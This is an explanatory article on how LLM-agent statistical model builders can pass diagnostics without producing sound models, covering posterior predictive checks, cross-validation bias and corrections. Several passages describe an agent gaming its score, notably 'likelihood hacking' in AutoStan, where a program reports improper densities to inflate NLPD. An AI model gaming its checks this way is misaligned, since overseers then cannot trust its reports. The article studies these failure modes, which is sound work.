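# Goodhart effects when automated model builders revise until diagnostics pass

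## How automated builders revise and check statistical models

An automated model builder is a computer system that proposes statistical models, fits them to data and revises them. Most recent builders are language-model agents, in which a large language model writes the statistical model as code, runs it, reads the results of some checks and changes the code. Statisticians devised those checks to find out where a model is wrong. If an agent keeps revising until the checks pass, the checks become its target, and a pass can then be much weaker evidence that the model is sound. This is an example of a Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which optimising a measure weakens its link to what it stands for.

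### A model, a prior and a posterior

Suppose a librarian knows how many books each of 200 members borrowed last month, 600 loans in all. A statistical model describes how such numbers could have come about, with some quantities left unknown. In a very simple model, all members borrow at the same average rate, and their counts vary around it as they would if loans were independent events occurring at a steady pace (a Poisson distribution). The only unknown is the rate.

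Before opening the records, the librarian has some idea of the rate and knows that fifty books a month is very unlikely. The *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible rates that expresses this idea, for example by putting most of its weight below ten. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each rate by the probability of the recorded counts at that rate, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The new distribution is the *posterior*. Nearly all of its weight here is between 2.7 and 3.3 books a month, because 200 members are a lot of evidence about a single number. To see what the fitted model predicts, the librarian can draw a rate from the posterior, simulate 200 members' monthly counts at that rate, and repeat this a few thousand times.

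A *probabilistic program* is the same model written as code, with one line for the prior and one for how the counts arise from the rate. Given the program and the data, software such as Stan or PyMC approximates the posterior, usually by drawing thousands of samples from it, so the analyst does not have to program the Bayesian arithmetic. This suits language models because one that can write code can write almost any statistical model and leave the computing to the sampler.

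However, fitting produces a posterior whatever the data look like, as Blei (2014) points out in *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*. Suppose 60 of the 200 members borrowed nothing and one borrowed 22 books. At a single rate of three, only about ten members (5%) would have no loans, and a count of 22 would be practically impossible. The posterior for the rate would still be just as narrow as before, so someone has to compare the fitted model with the data to notice the problem.

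### Box's loop, and who runs it now

Blei calls the cycle of building, fitting, criticising and revising a model "Box's loop", after the statistician George Box, who developed the idea with collaborators in papers from the 1960s and 1970s. The analyst formulates a simple model based on the structure they believe the data has, then uses an inference algorithm to approximate the posterior. They use the posterior to test the model against the data and find where it succeeds and fails. If the model is good enough, they use it. Otherwise, they revise it where the test found problems and repeat the cycle. For the librarian, the sixty members who borrowed nothing would suggest a second kind of member who never borrows, and the next program would include an unknown share of them.

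Box was thinking of experimental science, where the cycle includes designing experiments and collecting data. Blei extends it to existing data, where an analyst may repeat the cycle many times on one data set. One of his examples is Belin and Rubin's 1995 analysis of response times on a psychological task among people with and without schizophrenia. Belin and Rubin built four increasingly complex models on a single data set. For each, they compared three features of the real data with simulated data: the largest and smallest variance among the people with schizophrenia, and the average within-person variance across everyone. They then chose one model to assess on future data, so they had not revised it against the final test. Blei remarks that such features are hard to build into a model but easy to check, which is probably much of the reason a match on them carried weight.

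In 2014, by Blei's account, a scientific community carried out the loop, with one group publishing a model and others finding its faults and publishing a better one. A language-model builder goes through the same steps in minutes or hours. The language model writes the program, Stan or PyMC fits it, and an ordinary script computes scores and diagnostics. The *critic*, which names the model's faults, may be a second agent or the same language model with a different prompt. Some systems have no critic and pass back only the numbers. The language model then revises the program, and usually a fixed rule determines which candidate to keep. Automation can easily remove two protections of the slower process: critics who had not built the model, and new data. The system in Sun, Gordon and Ge's *Multi-Agent Systems for Traceable Bayesian Workflow* (2026) uses specialised agents to explore models,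 run the inference and interpret the diagnostics. It at least records every modelling decision, so a reader could work out how many attempts came before the final model.

### Three families of checks

A *posterior predictive check* compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. The analyst picks a feature of the data, called the *test statistic*, such as the share of zeros or the largest count, and checks whether its observed value would be unusual among the simulated values. Blei says the purpose is to find out whether a model is "good enough in the ways that matter". When a check fails, the analyst learns which aspect of the data the model misses.

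A *log predictive score* measures how much probability a fitted model gives to data points that were not used to fit it. These points can come from a test set that the analyst set aside at the start, or from *leave-one-out cross-validation* (LOO), in which the model predicts each point from all the others. The score is meant to expose a model that has fitted the noise in its data, because that noise will not recur. It is reported either as ELPD, the expected total, where higher is better, or as NLPD, the negative average, where lower is better.

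*Convergence diagnostics* check the computation. The sampler explores the posterior step by step, normally in several separate runs, called chains. R-hat compares the chains with one another. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would be as informative as the chains' correlated steps. A divergence marks a place where the sampler's numerical approximation broke down. An analyst uses these diagnostics to judge whether the samples can stand in for the posterior of the model as written. They don't test whether the model is sensible, and the librarian's single-rate model, for example, would converge without trouble.

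An analyst who wants the model to be right uses all of these diagnostics to look for problems. Blei distinguishes model criticism, which looks for the failings of one model without comparing it to others, from model selection, which chooses among several. Automated builders tend to combine the two, often using the same number to assess a model and to choose between models.

### What four builders feed back and select on

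Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) introduced BoxLM in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*. The system is now dated, but later systems followed its pattern. It used a version of GPT-4 that could read plots. In each round, a proposer wrote several programs and PyMC fitted them. A critic then received the best programs and their scores, the data, and the means and variances of the posterior predictive simulations, which Li and colleagues regard as something close to a posterior predictive check. The critic wrote advice in plain language, and the proposer started the next round from that advice and the top-scoring programs, ranked by the LOO estimate of ELPD or by *marginal likelihood*. Marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability a model assigns to the whole data set, averaged over its prior.

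In *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026), a general-purpose coding agent works without a critic. It receives 56 lines of instructions and a short description of the data, then edits a Stan file and calls an evaluation script that it can run but cannot open. The script fits the model and prints the NLPD on a hidden test set, along with the divergences, R-hat and effective sample size. The agent then keeps or reverts the change. One of its instructions is "NLPD is the only metric." It stops after three consecutive attempts without improvement, or after twenty in total. File permissions prevent the agent from reading the test data, but each attempt still gives it one number computed from those data.

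*AgentBayes* (Farhang, Erickson and colleagues) divides the work between two agents. An Interactor explores the raw data and the fitted posteriors by writing and running its own analyses and plots, then sends a compact report to a Modeler. The Modeler uses the report to write several structurally different Stan programs and fits them. The Interactor receives the scores and diagnostics for its next critique, along with any failed fits, which can reveal a misunderstanding about the data. This is the most open-ended criticism of the four, because the Interactor can make any comparison it can code. The critique influences which models the Modeler writes, but the system chooses the final model from the surviving candidates by highest ELPD alone.

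The language model has a narrower job in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026). It only proposes model structures, while numerical routines estimate the parameters, weigh the models and make the forecasts. The system also chooses new experiments, so new data arrive every round, which is closer to what Box had in mind. It weighs candidate models by their estimated evidence or by BIC, a rough substitute for the evidence that rewards fit and penalizes each parameter. When the best model's error on a predictive check exceeds a threshold, the language model proposes more structures.

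In the general version of the algorithm, the first check in a round is a fair test because it scores a forecast made before the new observation entered the fit. After the pool grows, the system refits on all the data and checks again, repeating this until the error falls below the threshold or it reaches the limit on expansions. Murphy labels these rechecks in-sample, meaning that the model has already been fitted to the data used to test it. In the chemistry experiments, even the first check uses residuals from the preceding fit.

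| Builder | What goes back to the language model | What decides which model survives |
|---|---|---|
| BoxLM (2024) | Written criticism and the best programs so far; the critic also gets scores and posterior predictive means and variances | ELPD by LOO, or marginal likelihood |
| AutoStan (2026) | NLPD on hidden test data; divergences, R-hat, effective sample size | NLPD on the same test data |
| AgentBayes (2026) | The Interactor's report; ELPD by LOO; convergence diagnostics; failed fits | Highest ELPD among surviving candidates |
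| Model Discovery Agent (2026) | Observations and, where available, the errors of current models, once the check exceeds its threshold | Estimated evidence or BIC |

All four select models by a single number, which they mostly compute on data already used in earlier rounds of the same search.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, Goodhart observed that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known later wording is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the distribution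 of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If the discrepancy is usually small but occasionally enormous, a search for extreme scores will find the cases where it is enormous. For a model builder, further revisions are wasted under the weak form and make the model worse under the strong form.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four variants.

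The *regressional* variant comes from noise. If the measure is M = G + e, where G is the goal and e is random error, selecting for high M selects for both high G and high e. When G and e are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, on average half of any lead in M comes from error, so a candidate two points above the mean on the measure is probably about one point above the mean on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that this variant looks the easiest to overcome because Bayesian reasoning can adjust for the error.

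In the *extremal* variant, selection favors unusual cases where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The relationship can change suddenly, which makes the change harder to anticipate.

In the *causal* variant, someone changes the measure, or something that affects it, and this breaks the measure's link to the goal. For example, a teacher might drill pupils in test-taking, which makes one test score a weaker predictor of another, or alter the grades, which changes the measure without changing what pupils have learned.

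The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with its own aims. In a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

### Three routes to a pass

These variants group the mechanisms by cause. For model building, it is more convenient to group them by what the builder did to the model. A builder can get a passing result and leave the model wrong by selecting on noise, by patching only the feature that the check tests, or by corrupting the score itself.

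Any score from a finite data set is partly luck, so choosing the model with the best score also selects for luck, an effect called regressional Goodhart. If twenty models are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the best one will on average look almost 1.9 standard errors better than it is. Successive revisions of one model, scored on the same test set, have strongly correlated errors, so the real excess should be smaller, though not zero. Dürr reports a mild case in AutoStan, where one final model scored slightly better than the process that had generated the data. A rule that keeps whichever model scores best is enough to produce this effect, even if the proposals are generated at random.

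Patching can be harder to spot because it looks like good practice. Suppose the share of zeros is the only check in the library example. The single-rate model fails it, so the builder adds a group of members who never borrow. The best fit puts 29% of members in that group and gives everyone else a rate of 4.2 books a month. Simulated months now contain about sixty zeros, and the check passes. But suppose members in fact differ by degrees, from people who take a book or two a year to people who fill a bag every week. Then the group of never-borrowers does not exist, a count of 22 is still practically impossible under the model, and a librarian who relied on it would give up on sixty people, many of whom will borrow again. The share of zeros was good evidence against the first model because nobody had shaped that model around it. It is only weak evidence for the patched model because the builder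 added the group to match it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is causal Goodhart, and the closest parallel is a teacher who drills students for the test.

The builder did what a competent statistician might have done next. The library example is invented, so it shows that an automated builder could take this route, but not how often builders do. When Belin and Rubin did their analysis, they could count on their test statistics being awkward to build into a model, but a language model can now often add a component for a named feature in a few lines of code. Instructing a builder to be honest doesn't remedy patching or selecting on noise, because neither involves dishonesty.

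Corrupting the score means raising it by changing what it measures. Murphy warns of a mild form of this but does not report that it happened. Evidence averages the fit over the prior, so a prior that puts less weight on values that fit badly scores higher. If the language model looks at the loans first and then sets the rate's range to 2 to 4 instead of 0 to 100, the evidence rises fifty-fold while the posterior and the predictions hardly change. Murphy proposes either fixing the ranges from physical knowledge before seeing any outcomes or judging newly proposed ranges only on later data.

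AutoStan has a similar loophole. Dürr argues that over- or under-confident predictions cannot game the NLPD, because its expected value is best for the true predictive distribution. This is true when a program reports genuine probability densities. But the evaluation script computes the NLPD from a list of numbers written out by the agent's own program, and Dürr describes no test that they come from a proper distribution, nor any run in which the agent exploited this. Raising a program's reported likelihood by having it define something other than a proper distribution is called *likelihood hacking*. It corresponds to the teacher who alters the grades, and it becomes adversarial Goodhart when the agent pursues the score as a goal in itself. An agent could do this deliberately, but a coding mistake that omits a normalising term can also inflate the score.

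## Posterior predictive checks that a wrong model can pass

The patched library model passed its check because the builder had added a component for the one feature under test. A model can also pass too easily without patching, because a posterior predictive check compares the model with the same data used to fit it, and for some test statistics the fitting alone guarantees a match. How informative a pass is depends on which feature the check uses and on what the builder has already done to match it.

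### The posterior predictive p-value

Let y be the observed data, θ the model's unknown parameters and T the test statistic. Let r be a replicated data set, meaning one of the same size as y that the fitted model simulates. The posterior predictive p-value is the probability that the replicated statistic is at least as large as the observed one:

p = Pr(T(r) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫ Pr(T(r) ≥ T(y) | θ) π(θ | y) dθ

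Here π(θ | y) is the posterior. Nobody has to solve the integral on paper, because the posterior samples do the averaging:

1. Draw one value of θ from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size as y at that value.
3. Compute T for the simulated data.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and report the share of simulations in which T is at least T(y).

A p-value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely reproduces the observed feature. If T is the number of members who borrowed nothing, the librarian's single-rate model gives a p-value close to 0 and fails the check.

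### Why fitting pulls the p-value towards one half

Suppose a model assumes that n independent observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known variance σ², with a flat prior on θ. The analyst checks the sample mean, ȳ. The posterior for θ is normal with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n. Given θ, the mean of a replicated data set is normal with mean θ and the same variance. Averaged over the posterior, the replicated mean is therefore normal with mean ȳ and variance 2σ²/n, so it exceeds ȳ with probability p = 0.5 whatever the data. With σ² = 1, the check would return 0.5 even if half the observations were near −10 and the other half near 10, which the model would almost never produce.

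Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, trace such behavior to an apparent "double use" of the data, which first turn the prior into a posterior and then supply the observed value of T. One of their examples is a check that looks sensible. The model treats four observations as normal with mean zero and unknown variance, and T is the distance of the sample mean from zero. If that distance is large, the model is wrong. But the model can account for distant observations only with a large variance, which makes a distant mean less surprising. The p-value never drops below about 0.12, however many standard deviations separate the sample mean from zero.

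Bayarri and Berger propose removing the contribution of the test statistic T from the posterior before running the check. By their formulas, a sample mean ten standard deviations from zero gets a p-value of 0.12 from the ordinary check and 0.0004 from the adjusted one. Checking the sample mean divided by the standard deviation would also work in this example, but they warn that such a well-behaved statistic may be hard to find in a more complex model.

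Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, worked out how general the problem is. If a p-value is uniformly distributed when the model is true, it falls below 0.05 in 5% of data sets, below 0.1 in 10%, and so on. They call a p-value *conservative* if it falls below such thresholds less often than that. For large samples and roughly normal test statistics, they proved that the posterior predictive p-value of a true model behaves like 1 − Φ(τZ), where Z is a standard normal variable, Φ is its cumulative distribution function, and

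τ² = (V − Ω) / (V + Ω).

V is the sampling variance of T. Ω is the part of that variance that fitting the parameters can absorb, and it is zero when the expected value of T does not depend on them. When Ω = 0, τ is 1 and the p-value is uniform. As Ω grows towards V, τ shrinks to 0 and the p-value converges to 0.5, as it did for the sample mean above, and for values of Ω between 0 and V the check is conservative.

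A conservative check also misses faults. In some of the examples that Robins and colleagues analyzed, the check is at most a hundredth as efficient as the best available test, so it would need roughly a hundred times as much data or more to detect the same small fault. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) adds that rescaling the p-value to make it uniform does not restore the lost power. However, *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) shows that these p-values are not always conservative and that the false-alarm rate can reach twice its nominal level.

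### Looking for misfit or certifying a model

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it always shows a defect. He takes a single observation y with variance 1 and gives its mean a normal prior with standard deviation 100. If y is 500, five prior standard deviations from the prior mean, the p-value is still 0.486. Gelman thinks this is the right answer. The posterior mean is 499.95, so the fitted model predicts this feature of the data very well, and a rejection would only penalize a prior that hardly affects the result. He reads a p-value of 0.4 as a 40% chance, if the model is right, that T will be larger in a replication than it was today. Since he takes all his models to be false, he wants to find systematic differences between the model and the data rather than reject a model whose predictions fit.

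He doesn't defend every check whose p-value stays at 0.5. In his other example, an analyst has ten of an intended thousand observations, uses the model to fill in the missing 990, and checks the skewness of the completed data. The check then compares the model almost entirely with its own output, so the model would pass even if the ten real observations were badly skewed.

Gelman's defense suits an analyst who chose the statistic because a misfit there would matter, and who reads a pass as "no fault found here". In an automated loop, a pass is often the signal to stop revising, a meaning Gelman never claimed for it. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), on which he is lead author, concedes that revising a model after a failed check is "double dipping" and can lead to overfitting. It argues that a model whose assumptions have survived severe tests is still more trustworthy than a preregistered model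 that nobody tested. That seems right while the tests remain severe, but they can stop being severe after a single revision.

### One revision in numbers

Suppose the true counts follow a geometric distribution with mean 2, so the probability of a count k is (1/3)(2/3)^k and one third of the counts are zero. A builder starts with a Poisson model and checks the share of zeros. With plenty of data, the fitted rate is 2 and the model predicts e⁻² ≈ 13.5% zeros, or about 135 in 1,000 counts. The data contain about 333, so the check fails by a wide margin.

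The builder now adds a zero-inflation parameter w. A share w of the counts are always zero and the rest follow a Poisson distribution with rate λ. Two equations determine the fit:

(1 − w)λ = 2 and w + (1 − w)e^(−λ) = 1/3

Their solution is λ = 2.82 and w = 0.29. The match is exact because, for a given sample size, the likelihood of this model depends on the data only through the number of zeros and the sum of the counts, and two free parameters are enough to reproduce both.

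| | True distribution | Poisson | Zero-inflated Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of zeros | 33.3% | 13.5% | 33.3% |
| Share of ones | 22.2% | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| Variance | 6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Share of counts of 8 or more | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The revised model has a better likelihood than the Poisson and is closer to the true variance and tail. But it still predicts only six counts of 8 or more in 1,000 cases, when there will be about 39. The revision also increased the error in the share of ones from five percentage points to ten.

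For the share of zeros under a Poisson model with mean 2, the formula from Robins and colleagues gives a τ of 0.72. The check is already somewhat conservative for this model, since a true Poisson model would get a one-sided p-value below 0.05 only about 1% of the time. Once the model has a parameter for the zeros, Ω equals V and τ is 0. The p-value will then stay near 0.5 for any large data set with more zeros than a Poisson model allows, whether or not the new model is right.

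Other statistics, such as the largest count, would have caught the fault. The largest of 1,000 true counts is almost certain to be 12 or more, but only about 3% of data sets simulated from the revised model contain a count that high. The negative binomial distribution would have been a better revision. It also has two parameters, and it includes the geometric as a special case, so with enough data it would recover the true distribution. It would pass the check on zeros too, so the builder could not use that check to choose between the two revisions.

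### Having a language model write the test statistics

A natural response is to choose statistics that the model does not match automatically. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as BoxLM, uses a language model to choose them.

CriticAL gives a language model a description of the data set and the code of the statistical model, but not the data or the predictions, and the language model writes test statistics as Python functions. An ordinary script applies each function to the observed data and to the data sets simulated from the fitted model, then computes the p-value as above. Since many tests will produce some small p-values by chance, the script applies a Bonferroni correction, which in effect divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For each statistic that remains significant, a language model explains what the discrepancy suggests about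 the statistical model's assumptions. Another language model then revises the original program using the explanation and the Python function.

Many of the functions compare subgroups. For a data set on radon in houses, one function returns the standard deviation of the simulated measurements in basements minus the standard deviation on other floors. A model with a single noise level for the whole house could match the overall spread but still fail this check.

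Li and colleagues first tested CriticAL on synthetic data in which radon depended on the floor and on uranium levels. They added two irrelevant columns, county and soil, and started from a model that left out the floor. Of twenty critiques, five were significant, and four correctly identified the floor. The fifth identified only that the range of values was wrong, and the language model responded by adding features indiscriminately. An ordinary language-model critic, which was given the data and the predictions but ran no tests, often prompted revisions that added every available column.

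They then measured how often CriticAL raised true and false alarms. They paired data from a Student's t distribution, a negative binomial and a generalized linear model with either the correct model or a deliberately oversimplified one, such as a Gaussian for the Student's t. Each pairing had twenty fresh data sets, and CriticAL proposed 24 statistics for each. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold, and at any given false-alarm rate it found more real discrepancies than fixed checks on the mean and variance. This is unsurprising in theory for the Gaussian case, because a Gaussian has one parameter for the mean and one for the variance, so the p-values for those two checks stay near 0.5 however heavy the tails are. CriticAL instead proposed kurtosis, which measures heavy tails and doesn't depend on either parameter.

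Li and colleagues tested CriticAL on 36 real data sets, each paired with an expert-written Stan model from a public database. Language-model judges preferred CriticAL's critiques to the ordinary critic's about 97% of the time for transparency, 98% for being tailored to the problem and 76% for being actionable. Three doctoral students mostly agreed with the judges in a smaller blind comparison. When a language model revised the expert models using CriticAL's critiques, the best revision beat the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of data sets. CriticAL beat a critic that had seen only the program code by that margin on 53% of data sets and lost by that margin on 29%.

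These are good results for a critic, but the revised models could still be wrong. Li and colleagues measured improvement by leave-one-out ELPD on the same data that had prompted the critique, and they reported the best of many revisions. CriticAL also criticized each expert model only once. Repeating the process would add a problem, because the language model that revises the program receives the exact function that the program failed. It could add a component for that function, as the builder did for the zeros, and make the function useless as a check in the next round.

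### Revising against a fixed list

Writing new statistics every round would limit this problem, but many loops will use a short standard list because it takes little effort and makes models easy to compare. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what such a list misses. Its benchmark contains 200 cases in which a probabilistic program runs normally but has one of fourteen kinds of statistical fault. Posterior predictive checks on a short list (the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros) would have caught the zero-inflated model above on two of the four statistics. On the benchmark, predictive checks alone flagged 56% of the faulty programs and none of the correct ones.

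Some faults escaped detection because the model reproduced the listed statistics. A regression for probabilities or counts normally uses a *link function* to keep its predictions in the possible range. One kind of faulty program instead used the raw linear formula and clipped impossible values, which can still get the average and spread about right. Even the full set of checks, which included sampler diagnostics and a held-out score relative to the correct program, detected this fault in only 26% of cases. When a program ignored differences between groups, its overall predictions were sometimes wide enough to cover the data, and the full set of checks missed a fifth of those cases.

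Xu and colleagues also found that the checks helped when used as feedback for revision. They asked language models to write programs from neutral descriptions and then repair the misspecified ones. Across 98 misspecified programs from seven capable language models, diagnostic feedback led to a successful repair 84% of the time, compared with 46% when the language model was told only that something might be wrong. They judged success by how well the repaired program predicted held-out data relative to a program known to be correct, so the improvement is more than a higher pass rate on the checks. Any argument that these loops produce Goodhart effects has to account for the finding that, over a few rounds and on standard faults, revising in response to failed checks mostly produced better models.

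The experiment doesn't show how many wrong models would have passed if the predictive checks had been the only target. The stopping rule for repairs also required the held-out score to come close to the correct program's. That can't be checked on real data, because nobody has the correct program. The remaining 16% of programs may never have passed the predictive checks, or may have passed them and still been wrong.

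Xu and colleagues wrote a simple rule that infers the type of fault from the failed check. For example, it takes an unexpected number of zeros as a sign of zero-inflation, and too little spread in the model's predictions as a sign of overdispersion. The rule correctly identified 61% of the faults that the checks had detected. Several faults share a symptom, so a builder that responds to the symptom will sometimes add the wrong component, and the failed check may well pass afterwards.

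Xu and colleagues also found that an uninformative pass can do harm. They gave some language models only the results of unit tests, which checked that the program ran and returned numbers of the right shape. Every faulty program passed. In 228 matched repair attempts, the language models fixed 27% of the programs when told that all tests had passed, and 36% when given no test results. A predictive check that is stuck at 0.5 is similarly uninformative, so it might also lead a builder to leave a faulty model alone. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, so it remains a prediction, as does the wider claim that long runs of revision against a fixed list of checks will produce many models that pass but are wrong.

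*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) offers checks that control the overall rate of false alarms as an analyst repeatedly builds, checks and revises a model (Box's loop). This limits how often sound models are rejected, but it does not by itself stop a bad model from passing.

### Models flexible enough to absorb any discrepancy

A builder can also respond to each failed check by making the model more flexible, until no check fails. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, argues that expanding a model tends to make it harder to refute with posterior predictive p-values. His smallest example shows how averaging over the posterior can hide a fault. The model assumes that two observations, −10 and 10, come from one bell-shaped distribution with a scale of about 1 and an unknown center. Half the posterior's weight falls near −10 and half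 near 10. If the center is near 10, an observation of −10 is practically impossible, and vice versa. But the p-value averages over both halves, and a check on either observation alone returns about 0.165 because the half of the posterior near that observation fits it well. Cademartori suggests plotting the p-value separately for each posterior draw, which makes the conflict obvious.

This averaging can hide more when plausible parameter values predict more widely differing data. Cademartori measures that difference by how much information the parameters provide about replicated data, given the observed data. Replacing a model's single mean with a separate mean for each half of the data set makes this quantity approach twice its earlier value as the data set grows. He proves bounds that tend to worsen as parameters are added, but cautions that they may be loose and won't describe every model.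 Priors that tie the new parameters closely to one another can counteract the effect.

In the extreme case, a model is a list of the observed values with uncertain weights, and it simulates new data by drawing from the list. This is called the Bayesian bootstrap. The simulated mean, variance and share of zeros will all be close to their observed values. If the largest value occurs once in the data, it reappears in about half of the simulated data sets, so even a check on the maximum gives a p-value of about 0.5. Yet the model gives zero probability to any value that has not already occurred, including any new maximum. For continuous measurements, a check on the number of repeated values would expose this flaw, but only if someone included that check.

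*AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case in a system that writes psychological theories as PyMC programs, runs online experiments with human participants and revises the theories. The system had to explain which sequences of coin flips people find more random. Each experiment had two rounds of revision. In each round, a critic adapted from CriticAL proposed eight test statistics, and the theory-writing agent saw only those with p-values below 0.05. Early versions of the system produced models that blended many rules of thumb without expressing any particular hypothesis about how people think. Prystawski and colleagues responded by instructing the agent to make every model express a single, distinct hypothesis. They also subtracted a small penalty from a model's score for each line of code.

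With those restrictions, the system did well on simulated responses, where the true theory was known. Its best models were closer to that theory than the best of its starting theories, and results were notably worse without the rounds of criticism. For the human data, Prystawski and colleagues refitted each winning model to the two data sets not used to develop it and found similar results. This is fairly good evidence against simple overfitting, but the system collected new data before each new set of revisions, an advantage most model builders lack.

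The three independent runs with human participants ended with different explanations. In two of them, the winning models assume that people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. In the third, the winning model assumes that people compare how likely a fair coin and a more regular process are to have produced the sequence. The models' predicted choice probabilities typically differ by less than a tenth. At most one of these explanations can be right, and a check based on predicted choices would be unlikely to show which.

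## Cross-validation and test scores after many revisions

A log predictive score is computed on data left out of the fit, unlike a posterior predictive check, so it is a fair test of a single model chosen in advance. When a builder keeps the best-scoring of many revisions, luck tends to inflate the winning score. The amount of inflation depends on how noisy the scores are, how many candidates the builder tries and whether each revision builds on the last.

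### ELPD, LOO and NLPD

Let y₁, …, yₙ be the observed data. Once fitted, a model M gives any new observation ỹ a predictive density p(ỹ | y), which averages over the posterior. If p_true is the real distribution of new data, the expected log predictive density for n new observations is

ELPD(M) = Σᵢ ∫ p_true(ỹᵢ) log p(ỹᵢ | y) dỹᵢ

Nobody knows p_true for real data, so LOO uses the observed points in its place, with y₋ᵢ standing for all of them except yᵢ:

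LOO(M) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Exact leave-one-out cross-validation needs n separate fits. Software usually fits the model once and reweights the posterior draws instead. To leave out yᵢ, it gives each draw θₛ a weight of 1 / p(yᵢ | θₛ), so draws that make yᵢ more probable count for less. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) stabilizes the largest weights and provides a diagnostic for when the approximation is poor.

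The NLPD needs a separate test set, here of m points, and S posterior draws:

NLPD = −(1/m) Σⱼ log [ (1/S) Σₛ p(yⱼ | θₛ) ]

Multiplying a difference in NLPD by m, the number of test points, puts it on the ELPD scale. An improvement of 0.01 on 200 test points becomes 2 units. Each unit of improvement means that the model assigns the whole data set e (about 2.7) times as much probability density.

The standard error of a LOO score is √n times the standard deviation of its n terms. For normally distributed data that standard deviation is about 0.7, so a score from 200 points has a standard error of about 10 units. Most of this noise doesn't matter when comparing models, because a data set with many unusual points lowers every candidate's score. The remaining noise, in the differences between candidates' scores, can mislead a builder.

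### How much luck the best score contains

*Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) defines selection-induced bias as the chosen model's leave-one-out cross-validation score minus its true expected log predictive density. Statisticians have discussed this bias since at least 1974.

Its size is easy to work out when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose k models share the same true ELPD, E, and model j scores E + σzⱼ, where the zⱼ are independent standard normal errors. The builder keeps the highest score. The probability that all k errors fall below x is Φ(x)ᵏ, so the expected largest error is

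m(k) = ∫ x · k φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The winner's true ELPD is still E, so its score is too high by σ · m(k) on average.

With 200 data points, if the difference between each candidate's log score and a baseline model's has a standard deviation of 0.2 per point, then σ = 0.2 × √200 ≈ 2.8 in ELPD units.

| Equally good candidates | m(k) | Average bias, in ELPD units |
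|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.1 |

When only two models are being compared, McLatchie and Vehtari consider a difference of more than four units enough to choose safely between them. In this example, the best of ten worthless alternatives would usually exceed that threshold.

Under this formula, the bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 100 increases it by only a third. The bias also shrinks when the candidates make similar predictions. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls to √(1 − 0.9), or about a third, of its value for independent errors.

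The number of attempts can matter more when a builder revises one model step by step than when it makes a single choice among separate models, because lucky gains add up. Suppose each revision is worthless and changes the score by independent noise with standard deviation s, and the builder keeps a revision only if the score rises. Each attempt then adds 0.4s on average, so 20 attempts add 8s, whereas the best of 20 separate models with the same noise would gain only 1.9s. This is a prediction from arithmetic, and the actual excess will often be much lower, because small revisions have a small s and many worthless revisions also make the model somewhat worse.

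### Correcting the winner's score

Forward search is the closest parallel in ordinary statistical practice to an automated builder's repeated revisions. The analyst starts with no predictors and repeatedly adds whichever one most raises the leave-one-out (LOO) cross-validation score. McLatchie and Vehtari simulated this with 100 predictors, 15 of which were relevant. With few data points, the LOO score rose above that of a well-regularised model containing all the predictors, while the score on fresh data levelled off or fell. With more than about four data points per predictor, the selection bias in the LOO score was negligible.

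Their correction uses only the scores that the search has already produced:

1. Take each candidate's LOO difference from the current baseline.
2. Estimate the noise, σ, from the upper half of those differences.
3. Multiply σ by an approximation to m(k), which is 1.96 for 20 candidates and 2.58 for 100. This is the gain to expect if no candidate is really better.
4. If the best difference exceeds that threshold, leave it alone. Otherwise, subtract 1.5 times the threshold.

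In the 20-candidate example, the threshold is 5.5 units, and an apparent gain of 5.3 becomes a loss of about 3. The correction includes a factor of 1.5 because LOO errors tend to be negatively correlated with a model's true performance. When a data set makes a model's score too high, it has often also made the model's fit worse. McLatchie and Vehtari took the value 1.5 from a single published example and say that the right value will vary. On four real data sets, stopping the search at the highest corrected score gave better predictions on held-out data than stopping at the highest raw score.

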